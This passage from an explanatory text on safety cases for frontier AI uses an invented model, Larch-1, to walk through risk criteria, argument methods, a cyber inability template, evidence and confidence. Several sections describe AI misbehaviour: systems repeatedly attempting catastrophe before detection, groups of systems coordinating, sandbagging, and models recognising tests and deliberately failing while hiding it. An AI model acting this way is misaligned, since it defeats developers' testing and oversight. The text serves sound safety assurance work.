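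This reasoning fails when the worst outcome is bad enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* observes that if a release carries even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite. The expected harm is then also infinite, as is the benefit of any measure that makes the catastrophe less likely. The paper suggests that ALARP eases the problem, because a risk owner may still go ahead once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so someone must put a finite value on the catastrophe before ALARP can help.

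Even with a finite value, the answer depends heavily on estimates of tiny probabilities. Suppose a company counts human extinction as eight billion deaths at £2 million each. A measure that lowers its probability by one in a billion is then worth £16 million. If the true reduction is a thousand times smaller, the measure is worth £16,000. Nobody can measure such small probabilities for a new kind of system, so the decision would rest on a guess.

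A company that uses capability thresholds doesn't have to multiply probabilities by deaths, but it faces the same problem when it chooses a threshold. The worse the possible outcome, the less risk is acceptable and the lower the threshold should be. To decide how much lower, the company would need to know how risk rises with capability, but companies usually adopt thresholds because they can't estimate that risk.

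### From the top-level claim to sub-claims

Once a team has a scope and an acceptance criterion, it can write the top-level claim. Hawkins, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin, for which the claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". Three parts of the claim need explaining. The design document specifies which pump is meant, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that every hazard satisfies the ALARP rule. Hawkins emphasises that the team writes the claim down to find out whether it holds, not because it assumes the claim is true.

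A company can combine a fixed limit with ALARP. Larch-1's team might claim that, over the twelve months, the chance of an untrained person using Larch-1 to shut down a hospital's network is below one in 1,000, and that any further safeguard would cost grossly more than it is worth.

The team then divides the claim into sub-claims. In Hawkins's example, the hazard log lists dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection, and each becomes the subject of a sub-claim. Bishop and Bloomfield divide the claim by level of the system. A limit on accidents at a whole plant leads to limits on the failure rate of each safety function, then of the computer system, and finally of its hardware and software. Mylius derives the sub-claims from STPA. The system is safe if the team has prevented each loss, and the team has prevented a loss if it has prevented the hazards that could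 lead to it. The chain continues down to individual causes and the safeguards against them. When the company changes the system, the team can follow this chain to find the claims it needs to revise.

If the criterion is a number, the team has to divide it among the sub-claims. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So if Larch-1's team knows of four routes to a shutdown, it can establish a total probability of at most one in 1,000 for those routes by showing that each has a probability of at most one in 4,000.

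A team can stop dividing claims when tests or other evidence can settle each one. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that detects wildfires with a neural network and alerts the emergency services. One hazard is that the services miss a fire. Engineers derived three requirements from this hazard: the system must place a fire within 200 metres of its true position, report it within three hours of its start, and recognise 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument records. The other hazard is a false alarm that sends crews to the wrong place, so the system must raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The team has to meet all these requirements together, since it could easily detect more fires by accepting more false alarms.

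### Four published methods

Bishop and Bloomfield's method starts during design. The team lists the system's safety functions and the properties it needs, such as reliability and security. It then sketches possible designs, each with an outline safety case, and compares their costs, risks and needs for long-term support. After choosing a design, the team develops it in parallel with its safety case, including smaller cases for the subsystems, and joins these into a final case. The team then plans for long-term support, approval, monitoring and updates.

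The early comparison is meant to save money as well as lives. Assessing the software for the computer-based protection system of Canada's Darlington reactor took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing it, and the delay to the reactor's start cost millions of dollars. Bishop and Bloomfield therefore advise engineers to keep designs simple, make sure evidence will be available and avoid novelty, though the last is hardly possible for developers of advanced AI.

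Kelly's method, from his 1999 thesis, is a way of building the argument in GSN diagrams. Hawkins summarises its six steps as follows.

1. State the claim.
2. Explain its terms and context.
3. Choose a strategy for supporting it.
4. Explain the context and assumptions of the strategy.
5. Carry out the strategy, which produces new claims, and return to step 1 for each of them.
6. When evidence can support a claim directly, cite the evidence and stop.

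An author can use Kelly's six steps for any claim about any system, but the steps don't include finding hazards. Hazards appear only as context, in step 4. A team could follow all six steps with a hazard log copied from an older product.

Clymer and colleagues published the first proposal of this kind for advanced AI. In their method, the developer defines the macrosystem and the decision, lists unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders can't steal the model's weights. It then divides the macrosystem into subsystems, such as a model together with a second model that monitors it. Finally, it assesses what each subsystem could do alone, and then what several could do together.

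For a subsystem acting alone, the developer's response to failed attempts matters a great deal. Suppose that an AI system makes repeated attempts to cause a catastrophe, that each succeeds with probability s = 0.01, and that the developer catches each with probability c = 0.24. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. But if the developer shuts everything down as soon as it catches one attempt, the system must succeed before that happens. The probability is

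P(success before detection) = s / (s + c) = 0.01 / 0.25 = 4%.

Clymer and colleagues warn that real attempts are not independent, because a system that fails without being noticed may learn something about the safeguards. They suggest giving the system some practice attempts before testers measure its success rate.

The calculation also shows why they assess interactions separately. If a thousand systems act at the same moment, the developer has no time to respond to the first failure, and a shutdown after detection helps much less. Clymer and colleagues propose looking for strategies that are easier for groups of systems, estimating whether the systems could carry them out, and then considering whether they would. They admit that it would be hard to test a thousand systems together the way one can test a single model.

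In Hawkins's method, the team builds the argument and looks for ways the system may be unsafe at the same time. It uses Kelly's steps to develop one level of claims, then stops and searches for defeaters, which Hawkins calls challenges. It can answer a challenge in five ways: show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, add an argument for confidence in the disputed item, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or monitor for trouble once the system is in service. The team begins the next level only after it has carried out its answers. Independent review comes later, followed by monitoring and updates.

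For the insulin pump, one challenge is that patients might modify it, which the developers answer with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. Another is that people might not use it as the guide describes, which the developers address with training and audits. Hawkins wants authors to raise such challenges themselves because people who look only for support tend to find it. His pump example is simplified, and he leaves to future work whether independent teams can apply the method to complex systems.

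| Method | Starting point | How the team divides the main claim | Source of hazards | Search for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop and Bloomfield | Safety functions and required properties | By property and subsystem | Hazard analysis of candidate designs | Reviews of subsystem cases, monitoring in service |
| Kelly | Any claim | By a strategy that the author chooses | Outside the method | No separate step |
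| Clymer and colleagues | A decision to deploy | By unacceptable outcome, then subsystem | Threats that developers and testers think of | Separate step for interactions |
| Hawkins | A claim that the team sets out to test | By hazard | Hazard log | Challenges after every level |

The methods are partly compatible, and Hawkins uses Kelly's steps inside his own. They conflict mainly over when the work begins. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises Clymer and colleagues for concentrating on the decision to deploy. It argues that aircraft are safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout development, and that testing the finished product is only one part of the case. However, the method of Clymer and colleagues best fits the decision facing a developer that already has a trained model. It is also the only one of the four with a step for groups of AI systems acting together.

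### The BIG argument

Habli, Hawkins and their co-authors at the University of York think safety cases for advanced AI are too narrow. Their BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") is a template for the whole case, and more detailed York methods support some of its parts. The template has an argument about ethics at the top, one about the safety of the complete system below it, and one about each AI model below that.

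The ethics argument widens the case to cover how harm is distributed as well as how much there is. It has to show that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly shared, and that no group bears risks without benefiting. Larch-1's six-line case contains nothing about this. The company and its customers profit from the model, while patients at a hospital that has never used it bear some of the risk. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical techniques for turning ethical principles into specific requirements.

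The system argument covers the people, organisations and other technology around the model, and it must address operation both within and outside the intended conditions. Habli and colleagues also want to trace each claim about a model back to a harm in the world. Their example is a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can injure patients. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers reduced the model's figure to 8% by altering its inputs and penalising such changes during training. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so a safety case would have to justify the difference.

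Researchers studying general-purpose models have concentrated on dangerous capabilities because they don't know where people will use the models. Habli and colleagues agree that some behaviours, such as deceiving testers, are worrying in any setting. They want developers to rule these out with high confidence and to assess safety properly once somebody has chosen a use. This would add a lot of work for a model with millions of uses. Habli and colleagues themselves call for case studies on real systems.

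### Routes that nobody listed

True sub-claims establish the claim above them only if they cover every route to harm. For a claim about probability, the problem is easy to write down. Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities of harm by the n routes on the team's list, and u the probability of harm by any other route. Then

P(harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + u.

Evidence for the sub-claims limits the first n terms but not u. Larch-1's team could prove that each of its four routes has a probability of one in 4,000, and the total could still be far above the limit of one in 1,000 if u is large.

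The hazard log for the insulin pump, for example, covered low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps revealed a fourth hazard, an allergic reaction to the materials. All three original sub-claims could be true of a pump that seriously harms an allergic patient. In Hawkins's worked example, the developers add the hazard to the log and write a new claim about it. They also argue that qualified people compiled the log by a rigorous process, and they set up a way for users to report new hazards. Habli and colleagues likewise attach to the hazard list a separate argument about how the team produced, reviewed and updated it.

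Such arguments give reasons to think that u is small, but they are about the process, and a careful team can still miss something. For AI systems, Clymer and colleagues say that testers will inevitably overlook some threats. They suggest showing that the testers are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the likely attackers, and that the model is far from having the dangerous capability. A wide enough margin protects against some attacks that nobody has thought of, but only if they depend on the capability that the testers measured.

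Some routes don't involve an attack. Suppose Larch-1's company broadens its claim to cover any hospital network shutdown that the model contributes to. An IT contractor, working for the hospital in good faith, asks Larch-1 for a script to delete old user accounts. Because of a mistake in the script, it deletes the accounts that run the network, and the network shuts down. Larch-1 has found no unknown flaw and written no attack code, so both steps of the original argument may still be true.

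The team could make its list complete by definition by dividing shutdowns into deliberate and accidental ones. But it would still have to support a claim about all accidental shutdowns, and it can do that only by thinking of the ways they happen. STPA might help, since an analyst who considers each command the contractor can give would probably think of account deletion. But the analyst would need a diagram that includes the contractor, and the contractor would be left out if the team had drawn the system's boundary around the company and its API in the first step.

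## Templates and how they become a case for one system

A team that uses a template doesn't have to divide its top-level claim from scratch, because somebody else has already chosen the sub-claims, usually by generalising from earlier safety cases. This can save a lot of work. Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* that a case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents. But the team also inherits any gap in the list of hazards the template was based on.

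### Blanks and assumptions

A template fixes the wording of the claims, how they support one another, and often the kind of evidence that belongs under each. One computer security template that Odu and colleagues used starts with the goal "{System} satisfies security requirements", and the writer of a case replaces "{System}" with the name of a product. Further down is a goal that the product's design withstands one particular threat, and the writer repeats this goal for every threat on the list. GSN has symbols for such instructions. A small triangle under a box marks an unfilled blank, a hollow diamond marks a claim that still needs support, and a solid diamond marks a choice between ways of supporting a claim.

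The same template includes the assumption "All relevant threats have been identified". This assumption may be true of one product and false of another, but it contains no blank, so an author can fill in every blank without considering it.

To instantiate a template, the team fills in the blanks, attaches evidence about its own system, and justifies that the template's assumptions hold for that system. A missing justification is much harder to notice than an unfilled blank or a missing test report, because the wording of the assumptions stays the same whether or not anyone has considered them.

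### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an argument that a model can't give attackers dangerous help. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute. Their template appears to be the first detailed one for a frontier system, since the earlier papers they review contain only sketches. The main claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In CAE notation, the argument runs as follows.

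1. The developer splits the claim into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel attacks, which resemble nothing seen before. Tests can address conventional attacks. For novel ones, the developer relies on monitoring after release.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists "risk models", each with an attacker, a method and a target. Attackers come in seven tiers, from people with no technical skills to well-resourced states. The developer has to show that the system doesn't raise an attacker to the level of a higher tier, which Goemans and colleagues call "uplift".
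3. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which are practical stand-ins for a real attack. In the template these are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One set of exercises is about finding flaws and another is about exploiting them.
4. The developer sets a threshold for each set, ideally by measuring how well people in different tiers do without the model.
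5. The developer tests the model, either by itself or with human users, and compares the scores with the thresholds.
6. The developer argues that the tests brought out everything the model can do. This means ruling out weak effort by the testers and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms.

At most of these steps, the developer replaces a claim with others that are easier to check and adds a "side-claim" that the replacement is fair. Most side-claims need evidence, such as expert opinion, but Goemans and colleagues leave three as assumptions. One is true by definition, because every attack is either conventional or novel. Another, that weak effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons why a test might understate a model's ability, is doubtful. They define weak effort as falling short of what testers could reasonably foresee attackers doing. If attackers later discover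 a prompting technique that nobody foresaw, the test will have understated the model's ability even without weak effort or sandbagging.

To limit the work, Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" risk models, which involve the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a system that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This assumes that tasks rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for AI as for people. An AI system might fail a beginner's exercise and still write a thousand convincing personal emails in an hour, so a team has to justify its difficulty ranking for the system it is assessing.

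### Larch-1 in the template

Suppose Larch-1's team abandons its six lines and fills in the template. For its first risk model, it chooses an attacker whom Goemans and colleagues call a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next tier is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of experience. The claim becomes "Larch-1, version 1.0, does not enable a technical non-expert to find and exploit flaws in a hospital's network as well as a cybersecurity apprentice can."

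The team assembles 60 exercises in finding flaws and 40 in exploiting them. Larch-1 solves some of the exercises because many are much easier than the two tasks it failed 200 times. The table gives the average number solved. Each human group has 30 people. All the scores are invented.

| Who attempts the exercises | Finding flaws (of 60) | Exploiting flaws (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with internet search | 9 | 4 |
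| Non-experts with internet search and Larch-1 | 21 | 10 |
| Larch-1 with occasional hints from a tester | 18 | 8 |
| Apprentices with internet search (the threshold) | 27 | 16 |

Larch-1 and the people who used it did worse than the apprentices in both sets, so the results support the claim. Larch-1 more than doubled the non-experts' scores, but this doesn't defeat the claim, because only a rise to a higher tier counts as uplift. Enabling an apprentice to attack ten hospitals in the time it used to take to attack one wouldn't count either. Goemans and colleagues leave such increases in the number of attacks to future research. Larch-1's company has to decide whether this definition of uplift suits a product with thousands of users.

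The averages may also hide the people who matter most. If four of the 30 non-experts with Larch-1 each solved more than 27 flaw-finding exercises, the company should worry about those four, since one successful attacker can shut down a hospital.

After filling the blanks and attaching its scores, the team still has to justify the assumptions. One is that the exercises are a fair substitute for a hospital's network. People solving an exercise know it has a solution, whereas someone probing a real network doesn't know whether it has a flaw. The scores may therefore overstate how well people would do in practice. They may also understate it, because volunteers are probably less determined than criminals. Goemans and colleagues add that a company eager to release its model has an incentive to choose exercises the model does badly on, so outsiders should check the selection.

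Purchased attack code is a problem here too, since the template's technical non-expert has $1,000 to spend, while the study participants had only internet search and Larch-1. The team must either give participants a realistic budget or explain why money wouldn't help.

Even with good answers to all this, Larch-1's company would have only part of a safety case. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a short introduction to the paper, describes the template as a proof of concept. A full case for a current system would also need arguments about the developer's safety culture and the competence of its staff. The institute considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the thresholds. More capable systems would need further arguments, such as that safeguards prevent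 misuse.

### When the model gets new tools

Six months later, the company wants to release version 1.1. The trained model is the same, but it now has a web browser, a place to run code and software that lets it work through long tasks by itself. The case covers only version 1.0, so the team has to decide which parts it can keep.

That depends partly on which tools the earlier tests used. Under the strictest standard that Goemans and colleagues describe, testers equip the model with tools and such software, and keep improving them until further effort brings little gain. If Larch-1's testers already used tools at least as good as the new ones, the old scores may still hold, and the team needs to argue only that the new tools add nothing. If the testers had weaker tools, the team must go through the template again.

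| Claim | After the new tools |
|---|---|
| Every attack is either conventional or novel | Keep: still true by definition |
| The team has chosen the right risk models | Argue again: Larch-1 may now carry out steps that an attacker used to do by hand |
| Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Argue again: an attack may now unfold faster |
| The exercises are a fair substitute for real attacks | Argue again: real attacks have many steps, and short exercises may not test whether Larch-1 can now link them |
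| Apprentices solve 27 and 16 exercises | Keep, if the exercises stay the same |
| Larch-1 scores below the apprentices | Test again, both alone and with human users |
| The tests brought out Larch-1's full ability | Argue again, with the new tools |

When a claim changes, every claim above it must also be checked again, up to the top. Suppose that Larch-1 with its tools now finds 31 flaws and exploits 14. The apprentices found 27 in the first set, so the claim about finding flaws is false and the inability argument fails for this risk model. The team could reply that finding a flaw is useless to somebody who can't exploit it, but that would be a new argument, and attackers could work with a partner who can.

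The template is about AI that helps human attackers, and Goemans and colleagues leave AI that attacks by itself to future research. If the new tools enable Larch-1 to complete an attack alone, the team also needs a claim that the template has no place for. The team could miss this if it only fills in the same blanks with new numbers.

For this reason, turning a template into a fixed rule would be risky. Clymer and colleagues suggested developing arguments for AI into hard standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that standards are rigid, whereas the point of a safety case is to fit the argument to the system and its setting. A regulator might still prefer a common template because it makes cases easier to compare. The regulator could keep that advantage and avoid most of the risk by letting companies depart from the template if they give reasons.

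### A claim without an argument

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also criticises how the template supports its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The claim rests directly on three items of evidence: the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can take the system offline quickly. No argument connects this evidence to the claim, and the paper regards this as missing a core aspect of safety case notation, which is to explain why the evidence justifies the claim.

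The objection is not very strong if it is only about notation, because authors normally attach evidence directly to the lowest claims, as in the example diagram in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The more serious problem is that these three items can't settle this claim, because they are about what the company would do after an attack had begun. A company might monitor well and respond within hours, and its model might still make a new kind of attack possible.

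To repair the template, one would first have to weaken the claim, for instance to "Novel attacks using this system will be stopped before they cause unacceptable harm". The missing argument could then be about time. Let d be the longest time the developer needs to detect a novel attack, r the longest time it then needs to decide what to do and withdraw the system, and h the shortest time in which such an attack could do unacceptable harm. The claim holds if

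d + r < h.

Each quantity gets a sub-claim with its own evidence. Monitoring records and simulated attacks would support the figure for d, and a rehearsed shutdown the figure for r. Suppose Larch-1's company needs three days to detect an attack and one day to withdraw the model, but an attack could do unacceptable harm in two days. The claim would then be false even if the company had all three items of evidence in the original template.

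Goemans and colleagues had noticed much of this. Their defeaters include the possibility that harm may come faster than the developer can respond, and the strong incentives companies have not to shut down a product. In the repaired version, a reviewer can see that the speed of harm affects h and reluctance to shut down affects r. The repair also exposes a gap in the evidence, since nobody has good evidence about how fast an unknown kind of attack would do harm.

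### Reusing another company's case

A company that buys a model may hope to reuse the developer's finished safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried this in a 12-week role-play, part of a study on how to check that decision-makers understand the cases they approve. A team of four played the safety experts and decision-makers of RobotCorp, an invented firm whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. The chief executive wanted an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. In 2025, Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its AI lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming. The team treated that document as a supplier's case for a component, a common practice in safety engineering.

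The published inability case did not transfer well, because its top-level claim covered only use inside Google and its argument assumed that Google had good oversight of its AI. Barrett and colleagues point out that a customer acquires the AI without that oversight. They suggest that the case was really a control case, which is an argument that a system can't cause harm given the safeguards around it.

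The two companies also had different ideas of acceptable harm. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", but an earlier review led by Barrett took it to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million, at least 100 times lower. A case could therefore be sound for Google DeepMind and still permit an accident RobotCorp would consider intolerable.

Finally, the argument taken from Google DeepMind had weaknesses that would matter to anyone who used it. Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters for RobotCorp's draft case, and 11 concern this argument. For example, tools, memory and accumulated context might give the agent abilities that the tested model lacked, as with Larch-1's browser. The team kept the argument only as additional support and expects to delete it.

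RobotCorp's team responded by designing its own safeguards and limiting the agent to product development. It also changed the chief executive's decision from whether to approve the agent to whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence, with the aim of approving it later.

A finished case can be harder to reuse than a template because the blanks are already filled in. RobotCorp would have easily noticed a blank for the deployment setting in a template, but the published case already contained Google's setting, and later steps depended on it.

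Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply safety cases that customers can build on, with explicit conditions of use. Makers of components for cars, railways and industrial equipment already provide such conditions under their industries' standards. A true inability case, with no assumptions about oversight, would be very useful to customers, but Barrett and colleagues doubt one will remain possible for the most capable models. They cite the stealth of the OpenAI agents involved in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

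The trial had no real company, product or test results, and Barrett had already reviewed Google DeepMind's case. The trial therefore can't show how well an ordinary customer would do, and one with less expertise might have missed some of the problems. The mismatch of scope, however, is clear from the top-level claim alone.

### Drafts by language models

Instantiation is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it with language models. Odu and colleagues began with 92 published studies of templates and kept five that included both a template and a finished case based on it. The five cases are small, with 23 to 27 elements each, and concern a collision-avoidance system for drones, an underwater robot, a pump for painkillers, messaging software and an AI system that diagnoses eye disease.

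The researchers rewrote the templates as formal rules in plain text, so that a language model could follow the structure of the diagrams. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to write cases for the other four systems. Some prompts contained no specialist help, while others included the eye-disease case as an example, background information, the rules or all of these. The researchers ran each experiment five times, because the models' answers vary, and compared the results with the human-written cases. The models could produce cases that followed a template, but they struggled with some of the relationships between its elements and did less well than human experts. The researchers recommend a semi-automatic approach for now.

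Sivakumar (2024) tested an earlier model, GPT-4, in a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*. Sivakumar asked GPT-4 19 questions about the rules of GSN, then had it write safety cases for three systems and compared these with published cases. The measures used were sequence matching, which finds stretches of shared text; BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts short runs of words in common; and cosine similarity, which converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Sivakumar reports that GPT-4's cases were moderately accurate and highly similar in meaning to the published ones.

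High similarity doesn't show that a safety case is sound. Compare "Larch-1 cannot write working attack code" with "Larch-1 can write working attack code". Each sentence has six words, and they share five. In the simplest version of cosine similarity, which only counts words, the score is

5 / (√6 × √6) = 5/6, or about 0.83,

where 1 is a perfect match. More advanced versions try to capture meaning, but one wrong word in a case of several pages will still have little effect on the score. A draft could also match the reference closely while citing tests that nobody had carried out. Conversely, a better argument in different words would lose marks, and a draft that repeated the reference's mistakes would gain them. Sivakumar did assess separately whether the generated cases were reasonable.

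Both studies also used published cases as references. The models may have seen some of these in training. If so, the scores would be weaker evidence of how the models would handle a new system such as Larch-1.

A more recent system starts from a company's own documents. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a wildfire monitor made by the firm Catalink. The aim is to show compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, so the arguments are about security more than safety. A language model receives one legal requirement and a short description of the product. It searches the company's design documents, test reports and other records, refines its searches based on what it finds, and writes an argument that cites these records.

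The system produced 70 cases for seven requirements. The cases contained 356 items of evidence, of which 307, or 86%, referred to a document. Ikhwantri and colleagues regard the other 49 as useful signs of gaps in the company's records. They may be right, but the model might also have missed a document or described evidence that doesn't exist. They say the 86% measures only whether a reader can trace the evidence, not whether it is correct.

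They also trained a second model to judge whether one statement supports another. It was right 88% of the time on findings from an independent auditor, but the test had at most 30 pairs of statements, so it made only three or four mistakes. The wildfire monitor's product owner rated the second model's explanations for 60 judgements at an average of 3.06 out of 5. No one rated the 70 cases themselves in this way. Somebody at Catalink would still have to read the documents to find out whether the 307 references support the claims.

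## Gathering evidence and stating confidence

It is better to decide what evidence each claim needs before anyone runs a test. The software that drafted Catalink's 70 cases instead looked for evidence in records the company already had. People can also do this, writing the claims first and then searching their files for results that fit.

### Planning before testing

Suppose Larch-1's company is about to test version 1.1, which can browse the web and run code. Its plan for the claim about exploiting flaws might look like this.

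| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | Non-experts with Larch-1, version 1.1, exploit fewer flaws than cybersecurity apprentices without it |
| Evidence | Scores of 30 non-experts on the 40 exercises, with a log of every attempt |
| Result that would count against the claim | An average of 16 or more, or more than two people who solve over 16 |
| Testers | An outside firm that receives the same fee whatever the result |
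| Model | The exact version for release, with the same tools and settings |

If the team hadn't written down the third line, it could see an average of 17 and then find reasons why apprentices were a poor comparison. The last line may also need more thought. If the release version refuses to attack anything, low scores may reflect only its refusals, which a determined attacker might get around. The team would then also have to test a version that doesn't refuse.

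*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes safety case writing as motivated reasoning, because developers want to show that their own system is safe. That motive can bias which exercises a team chooses, even if nobody is dishonest. The bias is easier to prevent when the team has to defend its choice before it knows the scores.

Collecting existing results takes less work, and it is the only way to learn from past incidents. But the team can report results selectively, for example by running five sets of tests and reporting only the one that found no problems. Existing tests may also measure something else, such as how useful the model is to customers, and the team may discover just before release that it has no evidence for one of its claims. It can reduce selective reporting by deciding in advance which records to search and reporting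 everything relevant in them.

When a plan has to change, for instance because an exercise turns out to be impossible, the team should record the change and the reason, preferably before it sees any scores.

### How much a clean result proves

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto for a safety case method, says evidence must support a claim and also distinguish it from alternatives, including the claim's negation. Passing a test is not evidence that a model is harmless if a dangerous model would pass as often.

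Suppose that a test of an incapable model yields no dangerous finding 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the testers raise a false alarm, perhaps because they mistake a broken program for working attack code. Let b be the probability that a capable model also yields no finding. If the two possibilities were equally likely before the test, then

P(incapable | no finding) = 0.95 / (0.95 + b).

This is the earlier formula for accepted safety cases, with a test in place of the reviewers. The table compares a weak test with a strong one.

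| Test | b | P(incapable) after no finding | P(capable) after a dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Strong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If a tester with poor tools gets Larch-1 to write working attack code, the company learns nearly as much as it would from a better test. But if that tester finds nothing, the result is weaker evidence that Larch-1 can't write such code than a clean result from the better test would be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says of AI testing in general that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. It concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

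The value of b depends on the testers' prompts, tools, time and skill, and on whether the model performs as well as it can. The company could estimate b by giving the testers models that it knows have the capability, without telling them which ones. If the testers missed the capability in six of 20 such models, b would be about 0.30. This works only if those models resemble Larch-1 in the ways that make a capability hard to find.

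How much it helps to repeat a weak test depends on whether the second result is independent of the first. If it is, a second clean result raises the probability from 0.76 to about 0.91. If a capable model passed the first test because the testers used poor prompts, repeating it with the same prompts adds almost nothing. Barrett and colleagues explain that further evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first result alone, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. Larch-1's company would therefore learn more by hiring testers with different methods than by doubling the number of attempts.

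### Tests that a model might recognise

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case about scheming, which RobotCorp's team tried to reuse, shows how hard it can be to keep b low. Part of its argument is that the AI lacks situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises the test results behind this argument on six grounds, including their validity, coverage and strength. It objects that DeepMind relied almost entirely on behavioural tests without explaining why these were enough. Safety engineers traditionally combine testing with other evidence, such as formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment. The review concludes that the results can't adequately assure readers that the model lacks the two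 abilities. In the RobotCorp study, Barrett and colleagues also list doubts about inability evidence, such as the lack of measures against sandbagging and the possibility that a model recognises when it is being tested.

A model with both abilities could notice the test, fail it on purpose and hide that it had. This would make b highest for the models that matter most. If such a model produced a clean result 95% of the time, as an incapable one does, that result would leave the probability at its starting value of 0.5.

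None of this shows that Google DeepMind's model hid anything. One reasonable reply is that a model probably can't hide an ability perfectly from the moment it acquires it, so testers who examine each new version might catch the ability while the model is still bad at hiding it. But to rely on this, the developer would have to argue that it tests often enough and that the abilities don't appear together in a single jump.

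### How Assurance 2.0 treats evidence and doubts

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby divide the use of evidence into two steps. The first leads to a claim about what somebody measured, such as "Larch-1 failed in all of 200 attempts". The second leads to a claim that is useful in the argument, such as "Larch-1 cannot write working attack code". There is usually little doubt about the first claim, so safety case writers have to justify the second step with particular care.

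To judge whether evidence E discriminates between a claim C and its negation, they suggest measures such as one by the statistician I. J. Good:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

The ratio inside the logarithm is about 3.2 (0.95/0.30) for the weak test of Larch-1 and 19 for the strong one. A team also needs P(C | E), its confidence in the claim after seeing the evidence, but this confidence can be high even when the evidence is poor.

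In an invented example from Bloomfield and Rushby, software has about a 98.5% probability of being correct before testing and 99.5% after it passes its tests. Faulty software would pass the same tests 33% of the time, or 13% if someone first checks that the specification is clear enough to test. That check raises the ratio in Good's measure from about 3 to 7.5, but raises the final probability only from 99.49% to 99.85%. A manager who saw only the final probabilities might think both sets of tests were excellent, when most of the confidence came from the starting assumption. The people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" made a similar mistake.

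Once the evidence passes a threshold, the team treats the useful claim as true and reasons from it by ordinary logic. The method doesn't set the threshold. Barrett and colleagues presume this is because the right threshold depends on the system and how much harm it could do.

The team must also deal with every defeater, including those that reviewers find. It can refute the defeater, fix the problem or accept a residual doubt. Until it does one of these, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported.

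Accepting a residual doubt requires judging that its likelihood and worst consequences are small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish doubts that are negligible even in large numbers from minor ones that could add up. For example, 10 unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable, but 100 might not. A doubt that is serious by itself can't remain in the case as a residual doubt.

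This is difficult to apply to unfamiliar dangers. To accept a small doubt about whether its monitoring would quickly catch a novel cyberattack, Larch-1's company must estimate the harm from an attack nobody has yet imagined. Barrett and colleagues encountered this problem and suggest arguing instead that the people and systems affected could withstand such an attack and recover. That is easier to study, but an AI company has little control over how resilient a hospital is, for example.

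### How doubts accumulate

A safety case can look well supported at every point and still leave a lot of doubt about the top-level claim. Suppose the claim needs five sub-claims, and the team has 95% confidence in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is

0.95⁵ = 0.77.

Suppose an argument depends on five sub-claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true. The sub-claims may well not be independent, since one team of testers may have produced the evidence for several of them. Whatever the dependence, the probability that at least one is false is at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so the probability that all five are true is at least 0.75. It could be as high as 0.95 if the sub-claims are always true or false together.

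These figures apply to the top-level claim only if the five sub-claims together are enough to establish it. If the team is only 90% confident that they are, because it might have missed a route to harm, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.65.

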